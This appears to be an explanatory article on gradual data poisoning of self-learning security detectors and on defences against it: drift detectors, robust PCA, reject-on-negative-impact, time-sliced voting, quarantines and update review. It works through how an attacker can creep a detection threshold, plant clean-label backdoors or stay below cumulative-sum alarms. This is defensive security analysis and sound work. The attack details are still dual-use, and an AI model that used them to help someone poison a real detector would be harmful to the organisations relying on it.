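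Cheaper alternatives probably explain most of the gap between laboratory attacks and public cases, since there is direct evidence that attackers buy and use them. But the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how often intrusion detectors have been poisoned, because the most successful attacks would have been the least likely to become public.

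## Why is a steered detector hard to tell from one that is adapting?

A self-learning detector is supposed to adapt when its surroundings change. Legitimate changes and patient attackers both give it new data to learn from, and the true labels that might expose an attacker arrive late or never. Operators can use a drift detector, which flags inputs or periods that differ from a model's training data, but it can't show who caused the difference or why.

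### One change, two explanations

In this invented example, a detector monitors how much data a company's file server sends out each night. It flags any night above a limit and recalculates that limit every week from recent traffic. The limit starts at 100 GB and rises by 4% a week. The staff may have started backing up their work to an outside service, or an intruder may be sending out a little more useless data each week, planning to steal 140 GB of documents once the limit is high enough. The nightly totals are the same in both cases, but the detector should raise its limit only if the backups are the cause.

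Researchers describe drift with two quantities. P(x) is how common inputs with features x are, and P(y|x) is how likely an input with those features is to be harmful. Strictly speaking, only a change in P(y|x) is concept drift. But *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) explains that security researchers use the term for both, because in practice it is very hard to tell how much error each kind of change causes. Moving a university's classes online mostly changes P(x). A new malware family changes P(y|x) if its features match those of harmless apps.

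Poisoning with wrong labels makes P(y|x) appear to change when it hasn't, so an analyst who checked every label would discover it. But the intruder's useless data and the files in a clean-label backdoor attack really are harmless. Checking their labels doesn't expose the attack, because the harmful input arrives only after the model has changed. The earlier inputs may differ from legitimate ones only in what the sender plans to do later.

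Operators can't just ignore every change that attackers cause, either. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) names changes to the malware itself, such as new functions and disguises, as the main source of drift in malware detection. A classifier should learn from those changes even though criminals made them:

| Change | Who causes it | What the detector should do |
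|---|---|---|
| Staff start nightly backups | Honest users | Learn to accept the traffic |
| Malware authors disguise their programs | Attackers | Learn to flag the new versions |
| An intruder pads the nightly traffic | Attackers | Not learn from it |

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) point out in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that a model can't adapt if it rejects every new pattern as corrupt, and that an input that looks hostile today may be valid after a genuine change.

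### Counting errors

The most direct drift detectors track a classifier's mistakes. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) raises an alarm when the error rate rises well above its earlier level. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the distance between consecutive errors, which makes it more sensitive to slow changes and less sensitive to sudden ones. As Korycki and Krawczyk describe, many of these detectors have two alarm levels. At a warning, the system starts to train a new classifier on recent data, and at a drift alarm it replaces the old classifier with the new one. The alarm therefore speeds up learning, and if poisoned data caused the errors, the system trains on that data.

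Counting errors also requires true labels. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* notes that error-based methods are considered more reliable than comparing data, but it compares data because error-based methods have limitations for malware. One limitation is the supply of labels. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. The system of Camarda and colleagues sends an analyst only the least certain records and reports drift if accuracy on them falls below a threshold. Those records would rarely include poison that the model classifies confidently.

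Even perfect labels wouldn't help with the file server. Every padded night is harmless and the detector correctly accepts it, so there are no errors to count until the theft. A steady error rate also doesn't prove that nothing has changed. According to *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), a paper on phishing detection, the expected error can rise, fall or stay the same when both P(x) and P(y|x) change.

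### Comparing new data with old

Other drift detectors compare recent inputs with earlier ones. They need no labels, but they can't detect a change in P(y|x) that leaves P(x) unchanged. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes this kind of drift as harder to observe and more damaging than a shift in the inputs alone.

Two tools used for malware, CADE and Transcendent, judge individual samples instead of whole periods. For CADE, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, trained a neural network to compress each sample into a few numbers, so that samples of the same class lie close together and samples of different classes lie far apart. The tool then gives a new sample a score for each class:

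score = |d − m| / MAD

Here d is the sample's distance from the centre of the class, m is the median distance of that class's training samples, and MAD measures how much those distances typically vary. CADE flags a sample if it scores above 3.5 for every class. If m is 2 and MAD is 0.4, a sample at distance 3 scores 2.5 and fits the class, but one at distance 3.6 scores 4 and doesn't.

Yang, Guo and colleagues tested whether CADE could recognise a new malware family by leaving each of eight Android families out of the training data in turn and checking whether CADE flagged it. CADE's average F1 score was 0.96, against 0.80 for Transcend, an older tool. F1 combines the share of flagged samples that are new with the share of new samples that the tool flags, and a perfect score is 1. These scores are for an analyst who works down a ranked list of suspicious samples and stops at the best possible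 point, which nobody would know in practice. In a test on a security company's Windows malware, CADE learned ten families and then detected 153 of 160 new ones.

CADE can also pick out the features that make a sample unusual. For one sample of an Android malware family called FakeDoc, it selected 42 of more than 1,000 features, and many of the 42 concerned text messages. FakeDoc makes money by signing its victims up for paid text-message services, so these features would help an analyst understand what the program does, but they wouldn't explain why the sample had turned up in the data. Yang, Guo and colleagues list changes by attackers, changes in honest behaviour and unknown system bugs as possible causes of drift, and they assume that the training data contain no poison.

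Transcendent, the tool of Barbero and colleagues, measures how typical a sample is of the class that the classifier has predicted for it:

credibility = stored samples of that class that are at least as unusual / all stored samples of that class

Suppose a classifier labels an app harmless, and 20 of 1,000 stored harmless apps are at least as unusual as this one. The app's credibility is then 20/1,000, or 0.02. If the threshold for harmless apps is 0.05, Transcendent rejects the verdict and sets the app aside for further analysis. The 0.02 is not the probability that the app is harmless, and it contains no information about intent, because a new kind of harmless app could get the same value.

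Researchers can easily overestimate how well such tools detect slow change. The original study of Transcend joined two separate collections of apps, which made drift easier to detect. On a statistical measure of difference, the distance between old and new malware was 697 in that study, compared with an average of 190 in the data used by Barbero and colleagues. Their data covered about 259,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, and they trained on the first year and tested on each later month. Yang, Guo and colleagues used the same two collections as the Transcend study for their only test of change within known classes, so that test provides little evidence about gradual change.

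A patient attacker can also keep each sample below the threshold. If the operator retrains the tool on the samples it accepted, the tool's measure of what is typical will shift toward them. Retraining on the flagged samples is also risky, because an attacker can then get poison into the training data by making it look unusual. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study this attack against both CADE and Transcendent in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

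### Last version or fixed baseline?

Whether an operator notices gradual change depends heavily on what they compare the current model with. Suppose the operator of the file server's detector sets an alarm for any weekly update that raises the limit by more than 5%. Steps of 4% never trigger it. After nine updates the limit is 142 GB, enough for the intruder to steal the 140 GB of documents. After ten, it is 48% above its starting value (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48).

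The operator could instead compare each update with a baseline model, a stored earlier version that they believe to be sound. They could also use the baseline to decide whether to accept an update. An alarm for a total change of more than 10% would go off at the third update. But legitimate changes add up too. Once the company's traffic has permanently grown by more than 10%, this alarm stays on until somebody chooses a new baseline. If the new baseline already contains poison, the attacker starts again from there.

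A cumulative-sum test adds up recent changes but forgives small ones. After each update, the operator calculates

S = max(0, S + change − k)

where S starts at zero and k is the change per update that they are willing to ignore. With k = 1% and an alarm at 10%, the test goes off at the fourth update:

| Update | Change from last version | Change from baseline | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4.0% | 3% |
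| 2 | 4% | 8.2% | 6% |
| 3 | 4% | 12.5% | 9% |
| 4 | 4% | 17.0% | 12% (alarm) |
| 10 | 4% | 48.0% | 30% |

If the limit rose by 4% one week and fell by 4% the next, S would keep returning to zero and the alarm would not trigger. The Page-Hinkley test, an established drift detector, similarly adds up the differences between a classifier's current accuracy and an older average.

An attacker who knows k can stay under it. With steps of 1%, S stays at zero, and the limit passes 140 GB after 34 updates instead of nine. The test still makes the attack take almost four times as long. A baseline alarm at 10% would go off at the tenth step, so an operator has good reason to use both the test and the alarm.

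Neither alarm can identify why the model has moved. If the staff's backups grow by 4% a week, every number in the table is the same, and the cumulative-sum test goes off at the fourth update, just as it did for the intruder. To find the cause, the operator needs other facts, such as which program sent the additional data and whether anybody had set up a backup.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out more generally which changes each type of comparison misses. They considered drift detectors that compare a recent window of data with a reference window:

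| Reference window | Example of a change it misses |
|---|---|
| The period just before the recent window | A cycle exactly as long as the window |
| A fixed early period | A cycle exactly as long as the recent window, with the same average as the early period |
| All data so far | Changes within the initial reference period, if the data then stay at that period's average |

Using several detectors together helps, because the combination misses only what all of them miss. The theory assumes unlimited data, which makes even the smallest difference detectable, so its list of missed changes does not include slow growth. With limited data and an alarm threshold, however, a comparison of neighbouring periods can easily miss slow growth.

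The choice of window can also keep a drift detector from flagging some legitimate changes. Hinder and colleagues searched for a leak in a water network, where demand differs between weekdays and weekends. With one-day windows the detector flagged weekends, and with one-week windows it mainly flagged the leak. This works for regular cycles that the operator knows about, but not for a change such as a new backup service, which follows no such cycle.

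### Why accuracy can hold steady

Operators often monitor overall accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector judges correctly. In the earlier example of a day with 10,000 inputs, the detector caught 90 of 100 attacks and had an accuracy of 98.91%. Suppose that five of the attacks it caught were of one particular kind, and that after an update it misses all five. Accuracy falls only to 98.86%. If the same update also removes five false alarms, accuracy doesn't change at all:

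| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98.91% | 98.91% |
| Miss rate, all attacks | 10% | 15% |
| Miss rate, the particular kind | 0% | 100% |

This can happen by accident when a detector retrains on unpoisoned data, but an attacker has reason to aim for it. Counting misses separately for each kind of attack would reveal the change shown in the table, but it would reveal a backdoor only if the test inputs happened to contain the attacker's pattern.

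Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, give an extreme example of how little accuracy can reveal. They trained several classifiers on recorded traffic from a network of internet-connected devices and poisoned the training data. One classifier, a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as data arrive), was 94.2% accurate both without poisoning and with 40% of the labels flipped. Its other reported measures are exactly what a classifier would get by giving every record the more common label, so the tree had apparently learned nothing that the poison could damage.

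### Attempts to separate hostile from honest drift

Korycki and Krawczyk made one of the earlier attempts to build a drift detector that follows legitimate changes and resists hostile ones. They assume that legitimate drift becomes increasingly present as data arrive, while attacks may come periodically and usually make up a small part of the data. Their detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct incoming data and reports drift when the trend in its reconstruction error changes. One addition limits the influence of extreme samples on training, and another switches off inputs that look corrupted.

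They tested it on 12 data streams with between 1 million and 9.6 million samples each. In one type of attack they flipped 5% to 25% of the labels at random. In the other they inserted 10 to 100 "false concepts", groups of 250 artificial samples that form a consistent but false pattern. Even the largest of these attacks made up no more than 2.5% of a stream. The new tool came first on all 12 streams under both types of attack. These are the scores for the two streams that concern computer security:

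| Stream | Attack | Best of five older drift detectors | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by hijacked devices | Flipped labels | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Attacks by hijacked devices | False concepts | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Network intrusions | Flipped labels | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Network intrusions | False concepts | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The ranking is clearer than the scores. The paper defines the score as the share of accuracy a classifier loses under attack, but treats higher scores as better, so the tables probably show the share the classifier keeps.

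The false concepts did more damage than the flipped labels although they made up a much smaller part of the data, which suggests that a consistent pattern matters more than volume. Gradual poisoning is also consistent, but it doesn't fit the tool's assumptions, because the intruder's padding becomes more common every week, just as genuine drift is supposed to. Korycki and Krawczyk also measured only the classifier's accuracy over time. They didn't report how often the tool correctly told an attack from genuine drift, and accuracy could stay high even if the classifier had stopped detecting one particular attack.

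In *A Framework for Drift Detection and Adaptation*, Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva (2025) handle natural drift and attacks in one system, without trying to separate them. They argue that both have the same effect, a mismatch between the training data and the data in use. Part of the system searches for outliers and rejects those whose removal makes the model more accurate. On a widely used collection of network traffic, the system had an average F1 score above 99%, with each type of traffic counting equally. This average is a better measure than overall accuracy because it would fall noticeably if the system stopped detecting one type of attack. But a filter for harmful outliers seems poorly suited to gradual poisoning, where each sample looks ordinary and has almost no effect by itself.

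Nwokoye and colleagues tested whether drift alarms coincide with poisoning. EDDM, which measures the distance between errors, gave these numbers of alarms for three of their classifiers:

| Classifier | No labels flipped | 40% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 10 |

Poisoning increased the number of alarms for one classifier and reduced it for another, so an operator who saw 13 alarms could not tell whether an attack was under way. The table supports Nwokoye and colleagues' conclusion that drift is not proof of poisoning.

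Their other evidence for this is weaker. They checked whether alarms fell on poisoned samples. When they had added random noise to 40% of the samples, only one of 24 alarms did, though about ten should have by chance. No alarms matched in any test with flipped labels, though every alarm should match when every label is flipped. The alarms and the poisoned samples may therefore have come from different parts of the data. If so, the lack of matches means little. They also used far larger doses of poison than a patient attacker would.

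No study described here has shown that a program can tell gradual poisoning from natural drift using the data alone. In the real cases, investigators relied largely on clues about the senders, such as groups of accounts that voted alike. A drift detector that receives only features and labels lacks these clues, so operators who want to investigate an alarm need to record where each training sample came from.

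## Which automatic safeguards limit the damage?

Automatic safeguards can limit how far new data moves the detector, even when they can't distinguish a slow attack from an ordinary change. Some make training less sensitive to unusual samples, others remove suspicious samples before training, and others restrict how much new data can count and how soon. Most work well against large or sudden attacks but less well against slow ones, and all of them hold back some legitimate changes.

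### Measuring spread without being misled by outliers

The chaff attack on backbone networks worked because a few large bursts add a lot of variance, which PCA uses to choose its directions. ANTIDOTE, the replacement that Rubinstein and colleagues built, measures spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

For the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the MAD is 1 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1.6. If an attacker changes the last value to 20, the standard deviation rises to 9.2 but the MAD is still 1. An attacker would have to control half of the data to make the MAD as large as they like.

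ANTIDOTE centres the traffic data on a form of median and then looks for the direction in which the median absolute deviation (MAD) is largest. No formula gives this direction, so the program tries many angles and gradually narrows the search. It then removes the variation along that direction and looks for the next one.

ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold differently. The original detector assumes that the residuals, the part of the traffic that the main directions don't explain, follow a normal distribution. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, found that extreme residuals were more common than this assumption allows. ANTIDOTE instead uses a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and fits it with the median and the MAD, so a few huge residuals in the training data can't raise the threshold much.

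Nelson compared the two detectors on clean and poisoned data. His miss rates for PCA differ slightly from those in the 2008 study of the same network:

| Training data | Floods that PCA missed | Floods that ANTIDOTE missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.67% | Overall performance nearly as good as PCA's |
| One week of chaff that raised traffic by 10% | 28% | About half as many as PCA |
| Ten weeks of chaff that raised traffic by 2% a week | Over 50% | Under 20% |

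These results depend on each detector's threshold, so Nelson also compared the detectors across all possible thresholds. ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than PCA without chaff and better once chaff reached 5%. Above 20%, PCA did little better than guessing. Even on clean data, PCA was poor at detecting floods between Chicago and Los Angeles, a weakness that ANTIDOTE's method of choosing directions largely removed.

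When chaff raised traffic by 5% or 15% a week, ANTIDOTE's miss rate peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because the detector flagged more of the chaff as abnormal and excluded it from the next week's training data. At 1% or 2% a week, the detector rejected only about 9% of the chaff and the miss rate kept rising slowly, though much less than it did with PCA.

The multi-week tests used simulated traffic whose normal pattern never changed. Nelson chose this because PCA often performed badly from one week to the next on the real recordings, even without an attack, so the results don't show how well ANTIDOTE would handle poisoning and natural drift together. The attackers also used chaff designed for PCA. The type that damaged PCA most was the least effective against ANTIDOTE, while simple random bursts worked about as well as they had against PCA. Those bursts shift roughly half of the readings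 by the same amount, and a method based on medians can't treat half of its data as outliers. Nelson leaves open what the worst attack on ANTIDOTE would be.

A median gives no protection when the attacker changes most of the readings. The intruder who pads a file server's traffic every night raises the median as much as the average, and an attacker who controls a sensor in a water plant can falsify every reading from it. A median can also fail to reflect legitimate changes that affect only a minority of readings. If staff run a large backup on two nights out of five, the median night looks the same as before, so a detector that relied on it might keep flagging the backups indefinitely.

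### Testing each sample before training on it

Another safeguard measures each sample's effect on the detector before accepting it. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which Nelson and colleagues proposed in their study of SpamBayes, trains one filter without the new message and another with it. It tests both on a quiz set of messages with known labels, repeats this with several random training and quiz sets, and rejects the message if adding it makes the filter noticeably worse.

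In a small first test with quiz sets of 50 messages, each dictionary attack message (spam stuffed with a whole dictionary of words) reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the attack messages without a false alarm.

Nelson's later version sets the cut-off automatically. It measures the effect of 50 messages from the existing training data and rejects a new message if its effect is more than three standard deviations worse than their median. He tested it on mailboxes of about 1,000 messages in which 1% of the mail came from an attacker:

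| Attack | Legitimate mail delivered without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Common words from discussion groups | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| One target email, half its words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| One target email, all its words guessed | 0% | 21% |

(In the last two rows, the percentages refer only to the targeted emails.)

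Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) removed every dictionary attack message but stopped few of the messages in targeted attacks. Even when the attacker guessed all the words in the target email, RONI rejected only 25% of the attack messages. RONI measures how training on a message affects the filtering of past mail, which may contain nothing that resembles the future email under attack.

The same weakness matters more when an attacker wants the filter to miss something. In another experiment, Nelson combined the text of legitimate emails with the headers of a particular spam message and assumed that users let the resulting emails into the training data as legitimate. When these messages made up 1% of the training data, the share of the attacker's later spam that the filter passed or marked "unsure" rose from about 10% to more than 80%. Other mail was hardly affected, so a test on ordinary mail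 would have very little to detect, though Nelson's published RONI results cover only the dictionary and targeted attacks.

RONI also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It rejected about 3% of non-attack messages in Nelson's tests, and he warns that it may reject a new type of spam that users have labelled correctly. Yet the filter's detection of spam rose from 80% to 87%, so some of the rejected messages had been making detection worse. The heavy computation is harder to avoid. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, point out that retraining for every sample is impractical for many applications, and that the method can overfit when there are few samples and many features.

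### How a thousand harmless samples can do harm

Testing samples one at a time has a more basic weakness against gradual poisoning. Suppose a detector flags every input that scores above 10, and each crafted sample raises this threshold by 0.001. The quiz set contains 200 known attacks, with scores spread evenly from 10.5 to 12.5.

Each of the 1,000 crafted samples moves the threshold to 10.001 when tested alone. No attack in the quiz set scores that low, so each sample causes no errors and passes. Together, the samples move the threshold to 11, and the detector misses 50 of the 200 attacks, or 25%.

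The operator could test each sample against the latest version of the detector, which has already been trained on the previously accepted samples. The first 500 samples would still cause no errors. After that, about one sample in ten would cause one additional miss, which is 0.5% of the quiz set. A rule that rejects a sample for a single error would also reject many legitimate samples.

Testing the whole batch would reveal all 50 misses, but not which samples caused them. The operator would have to search for those samples or reject the legitimate ones too. An attacker could also spread the thousand samples over many batches, so the operator needs a comparison with a fixed baseline here too. The batch test works only because the quiz set contains attacks close to the boundary. If the closest one scored 11.5, all thousand samples would pass together.

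Filters that look for outliers don't require retraining. Paudice and colleagues found that they greatly reduced the effect of poison optimized to do the most damage to linear classifiers, because those attacks did not limit how unusual a sample could look. Flipped labels were much harder to filter out. They did less damage than the optimized attacks to an undefended classifier, but more once the filter was in place. Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, also restored the accuracy of a poisoned intrusion detector by filtering its data before training. Samples chosen to look ordinary would often still get through.

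Nelson and colleagues tried a different remedy that leaves the attack messages in the training data and then adjusts the filter's thresholds. An attack that raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam may leave their order unchanged, so new thresholds could still separate them. During dictionary attacks, this stopped the filter from classifying legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail, the filter labelled almost all real spam "unsure", which would have left the user to sort it by hand.

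### Letting different periods vote

An attacker who was active for only a few weeks can't have influenced earlier data. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues use this fact to clean the training data of anomaly detectors. They split the data into short time slices, train a small "micro-model" on each and test every training input against all the micro-models. They exclude an input from the final training set if too many micro-models flag it as abnormal. The method needs no labels and works with different kinds of detector.

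The micro-models can vote out an attack that appears in 3 of 25 slices, because the other 22 were trained without it, but all 25 may accept an attack if the attacker has sent a little poison every day. The method also tends to remove legitimate new activity, such as requests for a web page that has suddenly become popular. Preliminary tests of an earlier version, reported in *Data Sanitization* by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, showed better detection of new attacks. This is evidence that the method can clean up accidental contamination, which is easier than resisting an attacker who knows about the vote. Cretu and colleagues recognise that an attacker could deliberately train the detector at one site, and they suggest comparing models from several sites, which would help if the attacker had poisoned only one of them.

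In their 2023 paper *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wenxiao Wang and Soheil Feizi developed a guarantee based on time. They describe an attack by its earliness (how long before the model's use the poisoning began) and its duration (how long the poisoning lasted). The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of poisoned samples. Their defence, temporal aggregation, combines the predictions of models trained on data from different periods.

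A simplified version with 25 separate weekly models shows why this works. Suppose 20 of them classify a file as harmful and 5 as harmless. An attacker who completely controls seven models can change the vote to 13 against 12 at most, so the verdict stands. In general, if the winning verdict has a votes and the other has b, the attacker must change at least (a − b)/2 votes to tie or overturn it. An attack that lasts six weeks or less touches at most seven calendar weeks, so it can't change this verdict, however many samples it adds. The same is true of an attack that began within the last seven weeks of data.

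The guarantee is only that the attack did not change the verdict, which can still be wrong. If a new type of malware appeared three weeks ago, only three of the 25 models have learned from it, and the other 22 may outvote them. An operator can use fewer or longer periods to make the system adapt faster, but then an attacker needs to control fewer models. Each model must also train separately, because a model that starts from last week's version inherits its poison. The operator must date data by its own record of when the data arrived, since an attacker can forge the creation date inside a file.

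This kind of vote sets a minimum length for a gradual poisoning attack. An intruder who needs eight weeks instead of one has to send data unnoticed for longer, but the guarantee does not stop an intruder willing to spend half a year.

### Limiting how much new data counts, and how soon

Capping how much each source can contribute makes it harder for an attacker to supply a large share of the training data, and that share limits how far they can move a centre-based detector. Suppose a training window holds 100,000 web requests and the operator lets each internet address contribute at most 100. An attacker who needs 16% of the window must then use 160 addresses instead of one.

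That would stop an attacker with a single computer, but probably not spammers with a botnet, like those who cast fake votes in web mail. A per-address cap also treats an office or mobile network as one visitor if its users share an address, so the detector learns too little from them and may raise more false alarms. Caps help less against backdoors and narrowly targeted attacks, such as the one on TikTok, because these need very few samples.

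Slower learning and longer windows delay the attacker but don't lower that limit, so they help only if someone uses the extra time to look for an attack.

A quarantine, which holds new data back for a fixed period before training, can delay an attacker by much more than that period. Suppose the file server's detector always sets its limit 4% above the traffic it has learned from. The intruder has to wait for the limit to rise after each increase in traffic. Without a quarantine, nine weekly steps push the limit past 140 GB, as before. With a four-week quarantine, the limit takes five weeks to respond to each step, so the same nine steps take 45 weeks.

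This multiplication happens only when each step of the attack requires the detector to have learned the previous one. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a malware classifier can submit all the files at once, so a four-week quarantine delays the result by only four weeks. That delay still gives antivirus engines time to correct their verdicts and investigators time to notice that hundreds of similar files arrived together, as in the Microsoft printer incident. The delay doesn't help against files that are correctly labelled and attract no attention.

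A quarantine slows the detector's learning from legitimate changes as much as it slows poisoning. In the file server example, the detector could keep up with legitimate growth of up to 4% every five weeks, and faster growth would set off alarms.

### Systems that combine several safeguards

Since each safeguard fails against a different attacker, combining them makes sense. *Neural Network IDS/IPS Intrusion Detection and Prevention System with Adaptive Online Training* (Vladov, Vysotska and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for company networks that does this. The system assumes that a limited share of the data may be corrupt in any way, limits the influence of extreme observations and mixes selected past examples into its updates. It also looks for new kinds of events, sends some of them to experts for labeling, trains on those labels and keeps an audit trail.

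In one of its methods, the detector compares how likely each observation would be during an attack and during normal operation, and adds up the evidence over time. "Clipping" caps the contribution of each observation, so a single extreme one can't decide the outcome. But the cap doesn't limit a gradual attacker whose crafted observations each contribute only a little. For example, a cap of 3 has no effect on observations that contribute 0.1 each.

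Vladov and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.95 and detection rates of about 92–94% in applied tests, and say that the system recovers well from drift. Their data included simulated floods of traffic. These figures measure how well the system detects attacks, not how far someone could shift it by poisoning its updates. The system is complicated, with separate modules for traffic, logs, logical rules and uncertainty, among others. They list its heavy computing requirements and its need for good labelled data among its limitations.

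### Resistance to disguise is a separate matter

Researchers also call a detector "robust" when it resists evasion, but that does not mean it resists poisoning. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied AdvDA, a detector that adapts to drift by aligning its representation of older labelled files with that of a small number of newer ones. The attackers in their study could change the files they submitted for judgement but could not influence training.

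They tested two attacks on Windows malware over five monthly updates. In one, called PGD, an attacker with full knowledge of the model makes small changes directly to a file's feature values. In the other, MalGuise, the attacker sees only the detector's scores and rewrites the program itself so that it still works. As a defence, Li and colleagues continued training the detector on disguised files:

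| Attack | Success without the defence | Lowest success with recent files disguised | Lowest success with older files disguised too |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 28.6% | 3.2% |
| MalGuise | 13% | 5.1% | 3.2% |

Against MalGuise, disguising only the recent files was the better choice. Also disguising the older ones reduced the attack's success by less than two percentage points, while malware detection fell by 32–44% and training took 76.8 times as much computation. Training a detector to resist either PGD or MalGuise gave it no protection against the other attack.

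These results are useful on evasion, but they provide no evidence that the defended detector would resist poisoning. Li and colleagues left two possible effects untested. The defence might indirectly help detectors that label their own training data, because fewer disguised files would enter it as "harmless". But the defence itself trains on recent labelled files, so an attacker who could corrupt those labels might also corrupt the defence.

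### What is left for people to decide

In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues tried to remove the human operator from the routine calibration and updating of anomaly detectors. On traffic from two sources, their automatic settings performed about as well as the best settings found by hand.

Choosing which data to trust is harder to automate. RONI needs a quiz set with correct labels, and in Nelson's tests that set came from the existing training data. If an attacker has already poisoned that data, RONI may preserve the poison's effect by rejecting honest samples that contradict it. Somebody also has to decide which attacks the quiz set should contain, because RONI can measure only the kinds of harm that the set tests for.

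People also have to judge whether rejected data is malicious. A message that RONI rejects may be an attack or the first example of a new type of spam, and a request that the micro-models vote out may be poison or a sign that a page has become popular. Feature values alone rarely show which, so somebody has to check where the data came from.

If a program automatically releases data at the end of a quarantine because nothing has triggered an alarm, a patient attacker only has to wait. Otherwise, a person has to review the proposed update and decide whether the detector should learn from it.

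## What should a person check before accepting a model update?

People who oversee a self-learning detector have the best chance of noticing gradual poisoning if they review how an update changes its verdicts, rather than the samples it learns from or the alerts it raises. An attacker can make every sample look harmless and avoid setting off any alert, but an attack meant to cause misses succeeds only if the updated detector misses something it would otherwise have caught.

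### One update, three reviewers

Suppose a company updates its malware classifier every eight weeks (all numbers here are invented). It trains a new version on 40,000 newly collected files, then tests that version on a reference set, a protected collection of known attacks and harmless cases that the company never uses for training. Overall accuracy rises from 97.0% to 97.2%, but detection of one malware family falls from 92% to 61%.

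The cause is 120 harmless programs in the new data that use the same unusual installer as the malware family. The classifier has learned to treat that installer as a sign of harmless software. Three new accounts uploaded 96 of the 120, each uploading four per week.

A reviewer might check a random sample of 200 of the 40,000 new files. On average, the sample would include fewer than one of the 96 files from the three accounts (200 × 96/40,000 = 0.48). If one did appear, the reviewer would correctly conclude that it was harmless and properly labelled. Checking all 40,000 labels would lead to the same conclusion.

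Someone reviewing alerts would probably welcome the update, because the false alarm rate falls from 2.4% to 2.0%. They would not see the malware that the detector misses, since it triggers no alert. Alerts about the affected family would become rarer, but that also happens when criminals switch to other malware.

A reviewer of the change runs both versions on the same 10,000 reference files and breaks down the results:

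| Reference files | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 5,000 | 4,880 | 4,900 | 10 | 30 |
| Affected family | 100 | 92 | 61 | 31 | 0 |
| Other malware | 4,900 | 4,728 | 4,759 | 14 | 45 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,700 | 9,720 | 55 | 75 |

The attack is visible in the second row but not in the overall miss rate, because both versions detect 4,820 of the 5,000 malicious files. The harm comes from the combined effect of the 120 programs, so nobody can find it by judging them one at a time. A reviewer can easily see it by checking whether the new version still catches the files the old one caught.

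### Comparing the new version with the old ones

In an update review, a person decides whether a changed model may replace the one in use. The review has to begin before the new model controls any traffic. Bursztein suggests a "dark launch", in which the new classifier judges the same live traffic as the current one but its verdicts have no effect. He also mentions backtesting on old data and A/B testing, in which the new model's verdicts apply to a fraction of the traffic. A/B testing is the riskiest option if the update may be poisoned, because real attacks can get through in that fraction.

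The reviewer should test the baseline model as well as the version in use, in case an attacker has spread the fall from 92% to 61% over many updates.

The next step is to list the inputs on which the versions disagree. The example has 130, few enough for people to examine. The list is also useful for live traffic, where nobody knows the true labels in advance, because analysts can concentrate on the disputed inputs. The patent *Deployment of Machine Learning Models for Discernment of Threats* claims a procedure of this kind, which checks whether two versions of a threat model disagree on the same file and compares their verdicts with a human's.

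Disagreement between the old and new versions of a model is not suspicious by itself. Krisiloff (2019), in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, describes an experiment at the security company FireEye with a public collection of 1.1 million Windows files. He trained a classifier on files from January to August, then retrained it with the files from September and October that it had misjudged. On files from November and December, accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new version made 246 errors that the old one had not, even though there was no attacker. Those errors were 0.12% of the test files, so the update must also have corrected roughly 700 of the old version's errors.

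Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call such new errors "negative flips" and corrections "positive flips". The change in accuracy is simply the difference between the two:

change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips

In the worked example, this is 0.75% − 0.55%, or 0.20 percentage points. An update with 20 positive flips and no negative ones would have produced the same figure. Ghiani and colleagues measured negative flips separately for malware on two collections of Android apps, updating the models every three months. On one collection, a neural network trained only on the newest data newly missed an average of 3.2% of malware per update, compared with 1.2% for one trained on all the data so far. The highest rate for a linear classifier was 6.4%.

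These figures give a reviewer a rough idea of what an ordinary update does. Losing 31% of a family is far outside that range, but the figures are averages over all malware. Files from one family resemble each other, so their classifications tend to change together, and an update with no poisoning could also cause large losses in one family. Small families are even harder to judge. If the reference set held only ten files from the family, a fall from nine detections to six might come from three nearly identical files.

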